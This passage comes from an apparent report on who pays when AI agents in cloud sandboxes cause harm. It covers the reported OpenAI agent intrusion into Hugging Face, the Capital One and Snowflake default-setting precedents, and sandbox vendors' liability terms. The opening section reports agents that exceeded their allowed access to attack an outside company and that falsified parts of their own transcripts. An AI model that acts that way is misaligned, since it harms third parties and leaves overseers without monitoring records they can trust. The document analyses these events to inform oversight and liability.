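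They also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see. The two findings may be about different copies of the records. Either way, a log that the agent can edit is unreliable for monitoring. A sandbox vendor could provide a more reliable record by logging network traffic itself.

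The assessment can't establish whether OpenAI's repairs work, because the planned repairs were outside its scope. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate. OpenAI could redact non-public information.

### Claims, inquiries and payments

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement but has not sued. It asked OpenAI for the agents' full logs and for $100 million of computing power to help its users build defences. Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, reported that OpenAI had agreed to neither by July 27. Four days later, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, described "good conversations" with OpenAI. Novak (2026), in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, thought he was hinting that his company was too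 small to fight a leading AI developer in court. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any payment since, which would leave Hugging Face with the cost of its own investigation and repairs.

On September 29, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which the agents had not attacked, filed a lawsuit asking a California court to bar OpenAI and its agents from accessing computers without permission. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit" and that the group seeks no damages. Hugging Face will therefore receive nothing from this case, even if the group wins. The group relies partly on a state law that prevents a company from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm autonomously.

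Officials have also focused on OpenAI. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company to examine whether its safety controls and oversight had broken consumer protection law. Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* reports that members of a US Senate subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for answers. Schneier, a security specialist, asked why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI under the federal computer crime law, and compared the incident to the Morris worm, an experiment that spread across the early internet in 1988.

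The law firm Lowenstein Sandler recommends that companies using agents rehearse an incident in which they do not yet know that the activity came from their own systems. OpenAI was in that position when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer. The law firm also advises companies to check for sandboxes their staff have left open, and to ask sandbox vendors whether their contracts require them to notify customers when an incident elsewhere on a shared platform reaches those customers.

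A clause requiring Modal to notify its customers would be useful if an agent crossed from one customer's sandbox into another's. No agent did so in July, so Modal would have had nothing to report to its other customers. Hugging Face, which most needed a warning, had no known contract with Modal that could have required one.

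## Who answers for an unsafe default: Capital One and Snowflake

A default is the setting that applies when the customer chooses nothing. Modal lets a sandbox contact any public address by default, which may have helped OpenAI's agents use one as a base. No court appears to have ruled on a default in an agent sandbox. The closest precedents are data breaches in ordinary cloud services, at Capital One in 2019 and at Snowflake's customers in 2024. In both cases, only the vendor could have changed the default for everyone, but customers have made nearly all the known payments.

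### How one setting affects thousands of customers

Many people keep whatever setting they start with. *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), by the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea, showed this at a large US company that stopped requiring new employees to sign up for its pension plan and instead enrolled them automatically, letting them opt out. Although both groups had the same options, 86% of the employees hired under automatic enrolment took part, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before.

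A cloud vendor's default works the same way, except that many of the people it affects have no say in it. If a clinic never opens the network settings of its sandbox, the vendor has in effect chosen the network rule for both the clinic and its patients.

An unsafe default works as the vendor intended, whereas a flaw does not. Vercel's filter had a flaw that could let data leak despite a customer's list of approved sites. Repairing a flaw rarely upsets customers because few of them rely on it, but some do rely on unsafe defaults, so changing one causes them problems. Vendors also have some control over whether a behaviour counts as a flaw. AWS rewrote AgentCore's documentation to describe what had looked like a flaw as intended behaviour.

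A customer's error is a separate case, because the customer makes a wrong choice. Modal's sandboxes block incoming connections by default, so the customer whose application OpenAI's agents took over must have deliberately allowed them. But a customer who leaves outbound traffic open may never have made a choice.

Breaches often combine an error with an unsafe default. In the Capital One breach, the bank made the error, and AWS's design made it much more damaging.

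### Capital One's firewall and AWS's keys

In July 2019 Capital One, one of the largest US banks, announced that a hacker had stolen data it stored on AWS. The breach affected about 106 million people in the US and Canada, according to the law firm Moore & Van Allen. AWSInsider (2019) reports that a misconfigured firewall was partly to blame. The firewall was the bank's responsibility under any version of the shared-responsibility model.

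Software on a rented AWS machine often needs a key to other AWS services, such as storage. AWS provides a service on each machine that gives out temporary keys and changes them often. AWS's *Instance Metadata Service (IMDS) v2* explains that this is safer than leaving a permanent key on the machine. But the original version of the service did little to check where a request came from. Capital One's firewall let an outsider send requests through the bank's machine, and the service treated them like requests from the bank's own software and gave out a key. The permissions the bank had attached to that key determined how much data the outsider could read.

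Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to investigate Amazon. They argued that Amazon "knew, or should have known" about the weakness and that its competitors had dealt with it years earlier, according to *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, published by Wyden's office. They also released an email that appeared to warn Amazon about the problem in August 2018, almost a year before the bank's announcement, American Banker reports. The FTC does not appear to have brought a case.

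Amazon replied, in a statement reproduced by PubKGroup, that the weakness was only one of many steps the hacker took after getting into Capital One's systems, and that the hacker could have used other methods instead. That is plausible for a single determined intruder, but less convincing as a defence of the design, because a safer design would have protected other customers too. Prosecutors accused the same hacker, a former Amazon employee, of breaking into servers that held data from about 30 other companies, according to The Hill's *Democrats call on FTC to investigate security of Amazon servers*.

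### Five years to a safer default

AWS introduced a second version of the service later in 2019. It requires a program to open a session before it can get a key, which makes it much harder for an outsider to get one through a misconfigured machine. Customers had to switch it on themselves. According to misczak (2024), a cloud security blogger, AWS did not make it the default because it feared breaking software that relied on the old version, which left customers' security teams to make the change.

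AWS then changed the default in small steps. In November 2023, it began using the new version for machines that customers start through the quickest route in its web console. In March 2024, it let customers make the new version the default for all new machines in an account (AWS, 2024). From mid-2024, newly released types of machine used the new version by default, although customers could still turn the old version back on.

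Older machines did not change automatically, and AWS's *Configure instance metadata options for new instances* tells customers that they must change them by hand. It also warns customers to check that nothing depends on the old version before changing an account's default. In 2024 a security researcher's blog, christophetd, described the result as "insecure defaults by default".

### The bank pays

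The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks in the US, fined Capital One $80 million in August 2020. It faulted the bank for failing to assess the risks properly before it moved much of its computing to the cloud.

Consumers sued both Capital One and Amazon. On September 18, 2020, a federal judge in Virginia let claims for negligence, breach of contract and unjust enrichment proceed, in part or in full, against both companies (Mealey's, 2020). Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Can't Avoid Consumer Claims From Capital One Cloud Hack* (2020) says Amazon "can't avoid liability", which overstates the ruling, because at that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and decides only whether the law could give them a remedy. Still, the ruling meant that a cloud vendor could face claims from people who had never dealt with it directly.

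Amazon joined Capital One in asking the judge to reconsider the ruling. They questioned whether Virginia's negligence law covers stolen personal information or only physical injury, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Joins Capital One to Question Court’s Cloud Hack Ruling* (2020).

Capital One settled consumers' claims for $190 million, and the court gave final approval in September 2022 (*In re Capital One Consumer*, 2022). That is about $1.94 for each of the roughly 98 million US residents affected, before lawyers' fees. It is unclear whether Amazon contributed. Because the case settled before trial, no court decided whether AWS should have had a safer default in 2019.

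### Snowflake's optional second factor

Snowflake stores and analyses data for other companies. Between April and June 2024, criminals used stolen passwords to log in to its customers' accounts. Snowflake offered a second login factor, such as a code from a phone, but did not require one, and these accounts did not have it.

The criminals took data from at least 165 organisations, including AT&T and Ticketmaster. Jungco (2026), in *Snowflake Hacker Pleads Guilty in 100M-Person Breach*, puts the number of people affected at 100 million or more, while the US District Court for the District of Montana's *Snowflake, Data Security Breach Litigation* describes an alleged theft of personal information about more than 500 million people. Part of the gap may come from counting records instead of people, since Ticketmaster alone lost 560 million customer records.

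teiss reports that Snowflake denied anyone had breached its platform and said its customers were responsible for second login factors. Evidence from Mandiant, which investigated the thefts, supports the denial. Mandiant traced every incident it handled to compromised customer credentials and found no sign of a break-in at Snowflake. But BTW Media, which summarises those findings, points out that Snowflake controlled the defaults, security guidance and login records, and that no single customer could change these for everyone.

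The customers' share of the blame also depends on how easy the safer setting was to use. Snowflake announced in July 2024, after the thefts, that administrators could now enforce a second factor for everyone in their account. Before that, a company that wanted full coverage had to rely much more on individual employees to enrol. The missing second factor therefore looks more like the result of a product that made the safe choice inconvenient than like 165 separate mistakes.

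### From optional to mandatory

Snowflake turned on multi-factor authentication by default for new accounts in October 2024, four months after the thefts ended. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the company presented its new login rules as part of a "secure by design" pledge run by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

Snowflake took much longer to tighten sign-in rules for existing accounts. It first planned that by August 2025 everyone signing in with a password would need a second factor, and that by November 2025 automated software could no longer use passwords. It then exempted people who connect through business intelligence tools, which turn stored data into charts and reports. Snowflake (2025) promised to end that exemption by March 2026.

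That date slipped too. Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* gives a later timetable:

| Period | Change |
|---|---|
| September 2025 to January 2026 | Everyone who uses a password on Snowflake's web interface needs a second factor |
| May to July 2026 | New users need a second factor everywhere, and customers can't create new software accounts that use passwords |
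| August to October 2026 | The same rules apply to all existing users and software accounts |

Snowflake says it made the last extension, from August to October 2026, because customers told it the earlier stages were complex. Customers can also extend deadlines themselves with a tool released in February 2026, according to Snowflake's release note *Feb 12, 2026* (2026). Trial accounts remain exempt, as do reader accounts, which customers can set up to share data with outsiders.

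### The customers settle first

Three of Snowflake's customers have agreed to pay a total of $41.5 million for their part in the breaches. Bloomberg Law's *Advance Auto, Neiman Marcus Settle Snowflake Data Breach Suits* (2025) reports that Advance Auto Parts, a car parts retailer, will pay $10 million and the department store company Neiman Marcus will pay $3.5 million. AT&T agreed in 2025 to a $177 million settlement over two breaches, including $28 million for the theft from Snowflake.

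Snowflake also benefited from its customers' settlements. In December 2025, the US District Court for the District of Montana dismissed the claims against Snowflake by people affected by the Advance Auto breach, and barred them from bringing those claims again. The court's *Order Granting Joint Motion to Dismiss Claims by Advance Auto Plaintiffs* (2025) calls these people "Releasing Parties", so Advance Auto's settlement probably released Snowflake too. The court issued a similar order for Neiman Marcus the same day. It is unclear whether Snowflake contributed to either settlement.

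The rest of the litigation continues. On October 28 and 29, 2025, the court refused to dismiss the remaining claims by consumers and financial institutions. These include claims under consumer protection laws in California, Montana and Massachusetts, according to MLex's *US data breach lawsuits against Snowflake, Ticketmaster move forward* (2025). Parents and students from Los Angeles schools, whose school district was also a Snowflake customer, can pursue negligence claims too, according to Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Loses Two More Bids to Dismiss Data Breach Plaintiffs* (2025).

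The two sides are now exchanging evidence, including some about the customers. In 2026 the judge ordered Ticketmaster to hand over material about its investigation and security spending, and fined it $5,000 for obstructing the process, as Law360's *Ticketmaster Can't Shield Breach Probe In Snowflake MDL* reports. In August 2026 the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order* added another lawsuit to the group. Snowflake also faces a class action in British Columbia.

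Many of the plaintiffs allege that because Snowflake operates under what it calls a "shared responsibility" model, it is jointly responsible with its customers for protecting the data. This would considerably extend the term's usual meaning, since such models don't normally create joint liability. The court has not ruled on the argument.

Snowflake's annual report, filed in March 2026, gives some idea of what the breaches have cost it so far. In the note *Commitments and Contingencies*, the company states that it can't estimate its possible loss from the breach cases but doesn't expect any current case to materially affect its finances. Snowflake also promises some customers and partners that it will cover certain claims that others bring against them because of Snowflake's conduct. Its losses under those promises were not material in any of the three years to January 2026. This is strong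 evidence that Snowflake had not reimbursed its customers on a large scale through those promises, though legal fees and lost business may have cost it more.

A Canadian hacker pleaded guilty in August 2026 over the compromise of the 165 accounts (Coker, 2026, *Canadian Hacker Pleads Guilty Over Snowflake Extortion Campaign*). A criminal conviction is unlikely to compensate many of the victims, so it still matters how the loss is divided between Snowflake and its customers.

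### Who could change the setting

| | Capital One | Snowflake |
|---|---|---|
| Whose layer failed | The bank's firewall, and AWS's key service made the error worse | The customers' logins, which Snowflake allowed without a second factor |
| Who could have changed the default | Only AWS, which had no safer version to offer until after the breach | Each customer for its own users, with some difficulty; Snowflake for everyone |
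| Who has paid | Capital One: $80 million penalty and a $190 million settlement, to which Amazon may have contributed | Customers: $41.5 million in known settlements |
| How soon the default changed | About five years for new types of machine; existing machines kept the old setting | Four months for new accounts; more than two years for existing users |

After a breach, the customer is easier to blame than the vendor. It collected the data, it has to notify the people affected, and its name is the one they recognise. It has usually made a mistake too, and the vendor can point to that mistake and argue, often correctly, that other customers with the same default were safe.

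This doesn't make the customer the least-cost avoider. One customer's mistake can't settle who should have acted, because the answer depends on costs across all customers. In an invented example, 5,000 customers each need ten hours to find and change a setting, at $100 an hour, for a total of $5 million. If the vendor could change the default for $500,000, including the cost of repairing what breaks, its fix would cost a tenth as much. The result reverses if the new default breaks something for most customers.

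It is hard to tell whether lawsuits made either vendor change its default. Amazon failed to get the Capital One claims dismissed in 2020 and kept the old default for another three years. Snowflake changed its default for new accounts a year before its own motions to dismiss failed. Snowflake may have moved faster because the thefts hit so many well-known customers at once, or because adding a login step for new users is easier than changing how other companies' software gets its keys.

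### Outbound access

A closed default would protect customers like the clinic, and anyone who might otherwise be attacked from a sandbox whose owner had never considered its network rules. Suppose a vendor has 10,000 customers, of which 4,000 need open internet access. If the default is open and 90% of customers leave it alone, 9,000 have open sandboxes. If the default is closed and only the customers who need open access switch it on, 4,000 have open sandboxes. If each open sandbox has a 0.1% chance per year of leading to serious harm, the closed default reduces expected incidents from nine a year to four.

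If each of the 4,000 customers spends two hours getting their access back, at $100 an hour, the change costs $800,000 once. It would pay for itself in the first year if each incident does more than $160,000 of damage on average. However, the change mostly protects people other than the customers who do this work, and third parties who are spared an attack won't know that the vendor prevented it.

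A sandbox could start with access to a short list of sites that agents commonly use to install software, and block everything else. This might get most of the benefit of a closed default with less trouble. The list would have to be chosen carefully, since some of those sites also accept uploads, as AISI's exercise showed. But this default would at least have stopped the clinic's agent from sending records to an unknown server.

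### Passwords on public addresses

A customer can give a sandboxed program a public address so that anyone on the internet can send it requests. In the Hugging Face case, the customer overrode Modal's closed default to do this and didn't require a password.

The vendor could require a randomly generated key for requests even after a customer opens the address, and make removing the key a separate step. That step would mainly protect customers who wanted to give colleagues access and had not considered that strangers could reach the program too. Customers could still remove the key for a public demonstration.

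The Snowflake case shows the limit of this protection. A single secret protects an account only until someone steals it, and software can't confirm its identity with a phone. A sandbox vendor should therefore require a second factor from the people who manage an account and issue expiring keys to software.

### How long a credential lasts

Mandiant found that some of the Snowflake passwords had been stolen as early as 2020. They still worked in 2024 because nobody had changed them, whereas a key that expired after a day would have stopped working long before then.

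Short-lived keys suit sandboxes, because most sandboxes don't last long. The vendor could make any key it issues expire with the sandbox, and customers with longer jobs could ask for a longer-lasting key when they ask for a longer-lasting sandbox. But if a customer puts a permanent database key in the sandbox, only the customer or the database's supplier can make it expire.

Short-lived keys also do little to stop a fast attacker. The keys in the Capital One case were already temporary, and the hacker still copied data about 106 million people. An agent can find and use a key within seconds. The customer also has to limit what the key can open, or the vendor has to keep the key outside the sandbox.

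### The case for loose defaults

Vendors have good reason to worry about breaking their customers' work. When Snowflake blocked passwords for automated software, Keboola's *Action Required* warned users of its data platform that older workspaces and saved connections would stop working, and that there was "no exception to request". Ishmukhamedov's *Important Update* (2026) gives a similar warning to users of Alteryx, a data preparation tool. These users had done nothing wrong, and some had to rebuild connections that had worked for years.

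Customers may also defeat the purpose of a strict default by working around it. Someone whose agent can't install a package may give it access to the whole internet instead of finding the one site it needs. Snowflake created access tokens as a "drop-in replacement for passwords" for tools that couldn't handle a second factor (Snowflake). A token can have narrower permissions and a shorter life than a password, but thieves can steal it too, so its safety depends on the limits the customer or vendor sets.

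Changing a default may be more disruptive for sandboxes than it was for AWS's machines. AWS could apply the new setting to new types of machine and leave old ones running. Nearly every sandbox is new, so if a vendor closed outbound access for all new sandboxes, its customers' agents could stop working within a day. Snowflake's approach would suit sandboxes better. The vendor could apply the strict default to new accounts immediately, and give existing customers a deadline and a list of the sites their sandboxes have contacted. Each customer could check the list and then approve those sites in one step.

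The vendors also argue that if only one of them closes its network by default, it could lose business to less careful competitors, and the average sandbox might be no safer. A developer who tries a new sandbox and finds that the first package won't install may try another vendor, and toolkits such as TanStack's make that easy.

The two breaches provide little evidence for this. If the senators were right that AWS's rivals had dealt with the key problem years before AWS did, the looser product also sold best. That could mean that customers prefer loose defaults. It seems more likely that few compared this setting at all, in which case a stricter vendor would have lost or gained little business over it. Outbound access is different because a developer notices a blocked connection almost immediately. The competition argument is therefore strongest for outbound access and much weaker for expiring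 keys or a second login factor, which a vendor can introduce for new accounts without getting in the way of a first test.

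## What sandbox contracts promise and exclude

The contract between a sandbox vendor and its customer largely determines how the two divide a loss. The standard terms of Modal, Daytona, E2B, Vercel, Cloudflare and AWS all limit what the vendor owes for a security failure to a year's fees or less, apart from small minimums for customers who have paid little or nothing. Most also require the customer to cover the vendor if an outsider sues over something the customer's agent did.

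### The clauses that decide who pays

Modal's *Software as a Service Agreement* (2026) caps what each side can owe the other at the fees for the twelve months before the events behind the claim. The cap applies to negligence as well as breach of contract. It has no written exceptions, even for data breaches, though courts sometimes refuse to enforce such caps.

An exclusion removes whole kinds of loss from the vendor's liability before the cap applies. Vendors usually exclude consequential loss, which follows from a failure indirectly, through the customer's particular circumstances. If a vendor's flaw corrupts a shop's order records, the cost of restoring them is a direct loss. If the shop then misses a delivery and loses a lucrative contract, that lost profit is usually consequential. Direct and consequential losses are hard to tell apart, so vendors also name the losses they most want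 to exclude. AWS (2026) lists lost profits, revenue, customers and goodwill, as well as the value of anything the customer stored.

A warranty is a promise about the product, and a remedy clause limits what the customer gets if the vendor breaks that promise. Cloudflare's *Enterprise Subscription Agreement* (2025) promises that the service will materially match its documentation. If it doesn't, Cloudflare can correct the problem or refund part of the fee, and the customer can't claim anything else for the breach.

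Other vendors sell their service "as is", meaning without a warranty. Daytona's *Terms of Service* (2025) define the product as a "secure, scalable" environment but disclaim any warranty that it will be secure. E2B's *Terms of Service* (2024) do the same.

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, usually from an outsider's claim. Suppose the clinic whose agent uploaded patient records had rented its sandbox from Daytona on standard terms, and the patients sued Daytona. The clinic would have to cover Daytona's losses, because those terms require customers to indemnify Daytona for any third-party claim arising from their use of the service. Under a provision on agents in Vercel's *Terms of Service*, customers who let an AI tool use its services agree to be "legally bound by the actions taken on your behalf".

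### Six sets of standard terms

These are the main terms for an ordinary customer, except that Cloudflare's are for enterprise customers.

| Vendor and date | Most the vendor owes | Named losses it excludes, besides indirect loss | Warranty and remedy | Who covers outsiders' claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modal, May 2026 | 12 months' fees | Lost profits, business interruption | Works as documented; Modal corrects faults | Customer, for intellectual property claims and unlawful data; Modal, for intellectual property claims |
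| Daytona, August 2025 | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is more | Lost profits, revenue, data and goodwill | None | Customer, for any claim from its use |
| E2B, December 2024 | 12 months' fees for the service at fault, or $1,000 if the customer paid nothing | Lost profits, business interruption, reputation | None | Customer, unless E2B's negligence is the only cause |
| Vercel, June 2026 | 6 months' fees or $100, whichever is more | Lost data, lost business, interruption | None | Customer, for any claim from its use |
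| Cloudflare, September 2025 | 12 months' fees | Lost sales, profit and goodwill | Matches documentation; correction or partial refund | Customer, for its data, its websites and forbidden uses; Cloudflare, for intellectual property claims |
| AWS, June 2026 | 12 months' fees for the service at fault | Lost profits, revenue and customers; stored content; downtime, apart from service credits | None | Customer, for any claim from its use; AWS, for intellectual property claims |

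The dates matter because some vendors can change their terms without the customer's agreement. E2B's changes take effect as soon as it publishes them, while Modal needs a signed agreement. Vercel issued a newer version of its terms in October 2026. ConductAtlas' *Vercel Terms of Service* (2026) identifies one important change, a new section on managed teams and accounts.

Caps like these are ordinary. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, reports this type of clause on 292 of 352 platforms in its page on Modal's cap, *Aggregate Liability Cap at 12-Month Fees*. But the category is so broad that its examples include a Netflix clause about events outside the company's control, so the count is poor evidence that twelve months is the usual limit.

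Under E2B's liability cap, a customer who has paid $20 in the past year can recover at most $20, while one who has paid nothing can recover up to $1,000.

The same agreements promise little about security itself.

| Vendor | Security commitment | Notice of incidents | Remedy for downtime | Testing the vendor's security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modal | Safeguards that follow its security documentation | Within 48 hours for personal data breaches | Separate agreement, on some plans | No general ban, but no reverse engineering |
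| Daytona | "Commercially reasonable" measures | None in the main terms | Separate agreement, on Tiers 3 and 4 | Needs written permission |
| E2B | No specific measures | None in the main terms | None in the main terms | Banned |
| Vercel | Reasonable policies and safeguards | None in the main terms | None in the main terms | No attempts at unauthorised access |
| Cloudflare | Separate security document | None in the main terms | Service credits, on written request | Needs written consent |
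| AWS | "Reasonable and appropriate" measures to help customers secure their content | None in the main terms | Service credits, for certain services | Not covered in the main terms |

Daytona, E2B, Vercel and Cloudflare require customers to report certain security problems to them, but their main terms do not require the vendors to report such problems to customers. Vendors often accept that duty in a separate data protection agreement, and EU law requires a company that handles personal data for another company to report breaches to that company.

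Modal's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) required notice "without undue delay", and the 2026 version adds the 48-hour limit. But the duty covers only personal data. If another customer's agent read the payroll company's source code, and the code contained no personal data, this clause would not require Modal to tell the company.

### Rules on dangerous use

Daytona, E2B and Cloudflare forbid customers to send or store malware. That is a strange rule for a sandbox, which people use because they don't trust the code they are running. If a planted instruction leads an agent to write malicious code, the customer may have broken the rule without knowing it. Under Daytona's and E2B's terms, a breach is also one of the grounds on which the customer must indemnify the vendor.

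Modal forbids code that would damage data or interfere with its service. It also forbids customers from giving third parties direct access to the service. The customer whose application OpenAI's agents took over had let anyone on the internet submit code, which arguably broke that rule if these standard terms applied. However, Modal lets customers open their applications to the public, so a strict reading of the rule seems unlikely. Modal does not appear to have accused the customer of a breach.

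All six vendors can suspend a customer in at least some dangerous situations. AWS and E2B can do so if the customer's use poses a security risk to a third party. These clauses allow suspension but do not require it, and Vercel states that it has no obligation to monitor what customers do. A vendor that failed to notice an attack from one of its sandboxes would therefore not breach these clauses.

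### What a customer recovers from a $6 million loss

Suppose a customer pays $5,000 a month for sandboxes, and a flaw in the vendor's isolation boundary lets another customer's agent copy its files. The customer loses $6 million:

- $4 million in profit from clients who leave
- $1.5 million to notify and compensate people whose data leaked
- $500,000 for investigation and repairs

The customer paid $60,000 over the previous twelve months, so under a cap of twelve months' fees it can recover at most that amount, or 1% of its loss. Vercel's six-month cap would allow $30,000, or 0.5%. AWS counts only the fees for the service at fault, so if $1,000 of the monthly $5,000 went to that service, AWS would owe at most $12,000, or 0.2%.

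The customer might not get even that much. Under Modal's terms, the only remedy for a breach of warranty is prompt correction, and the warranties include Modal's promise to safeguard customers' data. If the isolation failure were only a breach of warranty, Modal would have to fix the flaw but would not have to pay the customer.

The customer could instead argue that Modal broke its separate confidentiality promise, which might let the customer recover up to the $60,000 cap. A Cloudflare customer could not make this argument, because under Cloudflare's agreement unauthorised access to confidential information through a security breach does not violate the confidentiality clause.

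A low cap also makes a claim hardly worth pursuing. Daytona, E2B, Vercel and AWS (in its US contracts) send most disputes to private arbitration and bar class actions, so each customer would have to pay for its own case to recover at most $60,000.

Exceptions to the liability cap can greatly change how much a customer can recover. Customers with enough bargaining power often ask for a separate, higher cap on liability for data breaches, which lawyers call a "super-cap".

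| Terms for a data breach | Most the customer could recover | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve months' fees, with no exceptions | $60,000 | 1% |
| Five times annual fees | $300,000 | 5% |
| $3 million, with lost profits still excluded | $2 million | 33% |
| No cap and no exclusions | $6 million | 100% |

With a $3 million cap, the exclusion limits the claim more than the cap does, because it removes the $4 million in lost profits and leaves $2 million. If an arbitrator also treated the cost of notifying and compensating people as consequential, the customer would recover only $500,000. A customer that negotiates a higher cap should therefore also have the contract list which breach costs count as direct losses.

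### Outsiders have no contract to claim under

The clinic's patients can't use any of these terms against the vendor without a contract of their own. AWS, Cloudflare and E2B each include a clause that generally denies outsiders any rights under the agreement.

The cap does not bind outsiders either, since they never agreed to it. If the law gave the patients a claim against the vendor, they could seek their full loss. The vendor could then use the indemnity to pass that loss to the clinic.

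Under E2B's terms, the clinic might have to pay even if E2B was mostly at fault. Suppose a flaw in E2B's sandbox and a careless setting by the clinic together expose patients' records, and the patients win $1 million from E2B. Even if E2B was 90% responsible, the clinic would probably have to cover the whole amount, because the claim did not result "exclusively" from E2B's negligence. The terms don't cap what the customer owes E2B, but if the clinic pays $5,000 a month, they limit what E2B owes the clinic to $60,000, a year's fees.

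Daytona and Cloudflare also cap only their own liability, and Vercel and AWS exempt the customer's indemnity from the cap. Modal's terms are more even-handed, because the customer indemnifies Modal against a narrower set of claims and the twelve-month cap limits the customer's liability too.

Even a broad indemnity protects the vendor only to the extent that the customer can pay. If a clinic indemnified a vendor and then went bankrupt, the vendor would have to bear the patients' claim itself.

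### From the customer to the host cloud

If the flaw is in the host cloud's hypervisor, a specialist vendor may try to recover from the host cloud what it paid its customers, but the host cloud's contract also caps liability.

A hypothetical vendor with 100 customers like the one above would earn $6 million a year and spend $2.4 million of that on one host cloud, under terms like AWS's standard agreement.

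| | One customer affected | All 100 affected |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' losses | $6 million | $600 million |
| Most the vendor owes its customers | $60,000 | $6 million |
| Most the vendor can pass to the host cloud | $60,000 | $2.4 million |
| Loss left with the vendor | $0 | $3.6 million |
| Loss left with customers | $5.94 million | $594 million |

When one customer has a loss, the vendor's cap accounts for nearly all of the reduction in liability. The host cloud's cap is based on everything the vendor paid for the service and comes to $2.4 million, so the vendor can in principle pass the whole $60,000 on to the host cloud. When every customer has a loss, the host cloud's cap also limits what the vendor can recover, and the vendor has to absorb $3.6 million. In both cases, the customers bear 99% of the loss.

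The host cloud might pay less than these amounts. AWS sells its services without a warranty, and it could argue that the vendor's payments to customers are an indirect loss.

A claim can also start with the host cloud. Suppose an agent attacks an outside company, which traces the traffic to AWS and wins $2 million from AWS. Under AWS's standard agreement, the sandbox vendor must cover claims about its own or its end users' use of AWS, with no cap. If the vendor's contract with its customer resembled Modal's, the vendor could recover at most $60,000 from the customer, and only if that contract's narrower indemnity covered this kind of claim. The vendor would have to pay at least $1.94 million itself.

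Daytona and E2B have broader indemnities, which would protect them better if their customers could pay. Modal spends so much on cloud computing that it has probably negotiated its own terms with the host clouds, which could make its real exposure much smaller.

### What larger customers can negotiate

The best-known research on negotiated cloud contracts comes from Queen Mary University of London. *Negotiating Cloud Contracts* (2012), by Kuan Hon, Christopher Millard and Ian Walden, drew on interviews with cloud providers, customers and advisers and found that limits on liability were the most negotiated terms, ahead of service levels and security. *Contracts for Clouds, Revisited* (2020), by Johan David Michels, Millard and Felicity Turton, examined the standard contracts for 40 cloud services and found that broad limits on liability were still common. Neither study is about agent sandboxes,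 and the interviews are more than a decade old.

Vercel's two sets of public terms are newer evidence that more valuable customers can get better protection. Vercel's *Enterprise Terms and Conditions* raise the liability cap from six months' fees to twelve, cover the customer against intellectual property claims and add a warranty. The warranty lasts only 30 days from the customer's first access.

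The most valuable change is that neither the cap nor the exclusions apply to a breach of confidentiality by either side. In the earlier example, that could raise the customer's maximum recovery from $30,000 to the full $6 million. The customer would have to show that its files counted as confidential information and that Vercel had failed to take "reasonable precautions". That would be difficult if the cause was a previously unknown flaw in Firecracker.

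Vercel's enterprise terms also adopt the shared-responsibility model by name. Customers are responsible for their configuration, and Vercel is not liable for unauthorised access to the extent that the customer's acts or omissions caused it. If a customer left the network open, Vercel could use this clause to reduce or defeat that customer's claim.

An enterprise contract doesn't always raise the cap. Cloudflare's ordinary online agreement also limits damages to twelve months' fees, according to ConductAtlas' *Cloudflare Terms of Use* (2026). *Commercial Technology Law*, a commentary on Cloudflare's enterprise terms after an outage, calls service credits "effectively the best outcome a customer can hope for" in most such agreements.

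Large customers can also ask for audit rights, which let them check the vendor's security before anything goes wrong. Modal lets customers request an on-site audit of how it handles personal data if its documents are insufficient or if the law or a regulator requires one. A bank might want a broader right to examine the isolation boundary.

None of the six main agreements requires the vendor to carry insurance. A customer that negotiates a higher liability cap should also ask for an insurance requirement, because a $3 million cap is of little use against a small vendor that has neither $3 million nor a policy that would pay it.

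AWS (2025) requires its professional services suppliers to follow its security policy "in all respects", but it promises its customers only reasonable measures. The comparison is rough because those suppliers do different work from a cloud provider, but it suggests that bargaining power, as well as cost, affects these terms.

### The case for caps

Vendors have a good argument for some cap on liability. A sandbox that costs 10 cents an hour brings in $876 a year if it runs continuously. A $6 million loss would equal a year's revenue from about 6,850 such sandboxes.

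The possible loss also varies widely among customers who pay the same fee. One may use its sandboxes to draw charts from public data, while another processes medical records. If the vendor accepted unlimited liability and raised everyone's price to cover it, the first customer would subsidise the second. The second customer knows what it has put at risk, so it can buy its own insurance or keep the most sensitive records out of the sandbox.

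Unlimited liability is even harder to insure when one failure can harm many customers at once. A hypothetical vendor with 100 customers and $6 million in annual revenue would face $600 million in claims if a failure harmed them all. Capping liability at twelve months' fees would limit the vendor's total liability to about one year's revenue, regardless of how many customers were harmed.

These arguments don't show that twelve months' fees is the right amount. A vendor could offer a higher cap at a higher price, and the customer with the medical records might be willing to pay. Vercel's enterprise terms show that at least one vendor will accept much more liability for some failures.

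Customers know how much they could lose, but the vendor knows far more about how likely its isolation is to fail. E2B bans customers from testing its security, and Daytona and Cloudflare require permission first. Customers can read audit reports, but they will struggle to decide how much insurance to buy against a flaw they aren't free to look for. Third parties are even worse off, because they usually don't know the sandbox exists.

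## Liability in law when the contract does not settle it

A vendor could owe its customer more than the contract allows if a court refuses to enforce the liability cap, and it could owe damages to people who never signed the contract. Both kinds of claim are hard to win in the US because an agent's victims usually lose money or data, and many states bar negligence claims for purely financial loss. *Delta v. CrowdStrike*, the leading US test of a software supplier's liability cap, is still undecided. New European Union rules remove several obstacles, but only for individuals.

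### Four routes to a larger claim

| Route | What the claimant must show | Effect of a liability cap |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The vendor owed a duty of care, broke it and so caused the loss | Usually limits the customer's claim, but not an outsider's |
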